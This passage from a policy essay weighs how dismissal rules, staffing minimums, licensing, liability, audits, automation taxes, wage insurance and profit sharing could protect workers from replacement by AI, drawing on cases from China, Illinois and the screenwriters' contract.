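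Employers can most easily avoid a dismissal rule by not dismissing anyone. 周 interviewed a dental technician, Liang, who says two technicians now do work that used to take five. Bonuses have shrunk, and some of Liang's colleagues are preparing to leave. If they resign, a court has no dismissal to examine. 虎嗅网 gives the example of a company that uses AI so that three people can do the work of ten. The job still exists, so it is hard to show that anyone lost it illegally.

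Normal turnover can do the rest. If 30% of a team leave each year and the employer replaces none of them, a team of ten shrinks to three in less than three and a half years:

ln(0.3) ÷ ln(0.7) = 3.4

Beginners lose most from this, because they are the people the employer would have hired. A minimum staffing rule can protect them better than a dismissal rule. For example, the 2026 screenwriters' contract requires more streaming and pay-television series than before to employ two writers during production. But a staffing rule has to set a number for each kind of workplace, which is much easier for television series than for accounting firms.

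Every rule that depends on how someone did the work is hard to enforce, because people can hide their use of AI. A therapist could type a client's message into a model on a laptop and send back its answer, and a studio could ask an employee to retype an AI draft. Employers in China can give a reason other than AI for a dismissal. 虎嗅网 reports that some now cite poor performance or a reorganisation, which leaves courts to check mainly whether they followed the correct procedure.

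Audits would help somewhat. An inspector could compare staffing with output, check software and server logs, and interview former employees. It would be easy to catch a therapist who supposedly answered 300 clients in a day, but hard to catch one who used AI for a few difficult messages. 虎嗅网 advises Chinese companies to keep records of how AI affects each job and what retraining they offered, in case later rules require an assessment. These records would be useful to honest companies, but those companies are the least likely to need an audit.

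Professionals who need a licence risk more than a fine if they break rules on using AI. A therapist who let a chatbot treat clients might lose the right to practise, whereas a software company could close one app and launch another. Licensing works best for occupations that already require it, and most translators, programmers and customer support agents don't need a licence.

Liability can discourage risky uses of AI without anyone having to define a job. Suppose AI makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 uses, and each mistake costs the employer $500,000. Liability then adds an average of $50 to the cost of each use, which could make it cheaper to hire a worker who does the same task for $40. If a better model made that mistake once in 100,000 uses, liability would add only $5. A training cap could therefore strengthen this rule on use by keeping error rates higher for longer. Liability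 doesn't protect jobs where AI already makes costly mistakes no more often than people do.

Employers could also move the work abroad or lose it to new companies. Illinois addresses part of this problem by regulating the service offered in the state, wherever the provider is based. But it would be hard to collect a fine from a foreign app company with no office or assets in Illinois. The screenwriters' contract binds only companies that have signed it, so a new studio that made films entirely with AI could decline to sign it.

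In China, a company that has never employed designers has none to dismiss, and its lower costs might let it take customers from an older company that kept its staff. The older company could then dismiss people because its business was shrinking, and courts might accept this as a genuine change in circumstances. A rule that applies to everyone selling the service would prevent this kind of competition, but it would have to specify which tasks need a person, as Illinois does.

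Some customers will use AI themselves instead of hiring a translator or an agency, for example by asking a chatbot to translate a letter, and a rule on employers has no effect on them. A government could require human work when someone else relies on the result, as US immigration authorities do with certified translations. Nobody else checks work done for private use, so policing it would mean monitoring what people do on their own computers.

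Protecting workers can also make services more expensive. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults in a trial published in 2025, and it reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did. Illinois's law stops a clinic from offering such a chatbot as a therapist, even to someone who can't afford a human one. If that person goes without treatment, the ban has harmed a client without giving a therapist any work.

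The trial doesn't show that chatbots are safe for everyone, and Illinois had good reason to worry about untested ones. A state could allow systems that passed a clinical trial and ban the rest. This would protect clients about as well as a full ban, but it would protect fewer therapists' jobs.

Requiring companies to retrain workers has a similar limit, because it helps only if there are other jobs to fill. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to retrain 700,000 manual workers, but 虎嗅网 reports that the retailer expects robot maintenance to employ only about 10,000 of them. The rest would need other work, and most companies have less money than JD.com to help their workers find it.

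### Taxes and compensation

Rules on using AI for a job are meant to keep people in work. Large enough taxes can do that too, while insurance and profit sharing mainly pay people after AI has changed their jobs.

| Measure | Effect on replacing people | Does it cover an open-weight model run in-house? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's therapy law | Blocks it for conversations with clients | Yes |
| Screenwriters' contract | Removes much of the saving from an AI first draft | Yes, at companies that signed |
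| Chinese dismissal rulings | Make it slower or more expensive, but allow hiring freezes | Yes |
| 3% tax on AI companies' revenue | Almost none | No |
| Tax on employers that automate | Depends on its size | Yes, if officials can detect the automation |
| Wage insurance | None directly | Yes, if it covers any job lost to AI |
| Profit sharing | Little | Yes, if the employer must share the gains |

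Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a tax on AI use in a May 2025 interview with Axios. Under his proposal, perhaps 3% of the revenue an AI company earns when people use its models would go to the government for redistribution.

A tax of that size would hardly affect an employer's decision. In the earlier example, a model uses 100,000 tokens to complete a task that costs $40 when a worker does it. At $10 per million tokens, the model costs $1, and the tax would add three cents. To make the model as expensive as the worker, the tax would have to be $39, or 3,900%. Even then, an employer that ran the model on its own server could avoid the tax, because it wouldn't be buying tokens from anyone.

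A tax on the employer could close that gap. In October 2025, staff of the Senate committee on which Sanders is the senior Democratic-caucus member proposed a "robot tax" on large companies. It could slow the replacement of workers if it took most of what companies save by automating. But officials would have to decide which jobs a company had automated, and a hiring freeze would make that as hard for them as for a Chinese court. A high tax would also discourage uses of AI that help workers, unless the law distinguished them from uses that replace workers.

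Insurance avoids part of this difficulty because payment depends on what happened to the worker. In China, Liu Qingfeng, founder of the AI company iFlytek and a member of the national legislature, has called for a government-led "AI-unemployment insurance programme", according to The Star. Unlike ordinary unemployment insurance, wage insurance covers people who have taken a new job at lower pay. The United States used to offer it to some workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign competition. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years.

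Under the same terms, but without the age limit and the cap, the Hangzhou supervisor could have taken a job at 15,000 yuan a month and received another 5,000. The extra payment would have replaced half the lost income but none of the lost status or experience. It would have given the employer no reason to keep the old job, and might have made the supervisor more willing to accept the lower position.

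Profit sharing would give workers part of what a company gains from AI. It works well for people who stay, but those who leave receive nothing unless the law includes them, and people the company never hired are even harder to include. Unemployment and wage insurance also miss people who have never had a job, because they have no lost wage to insure.
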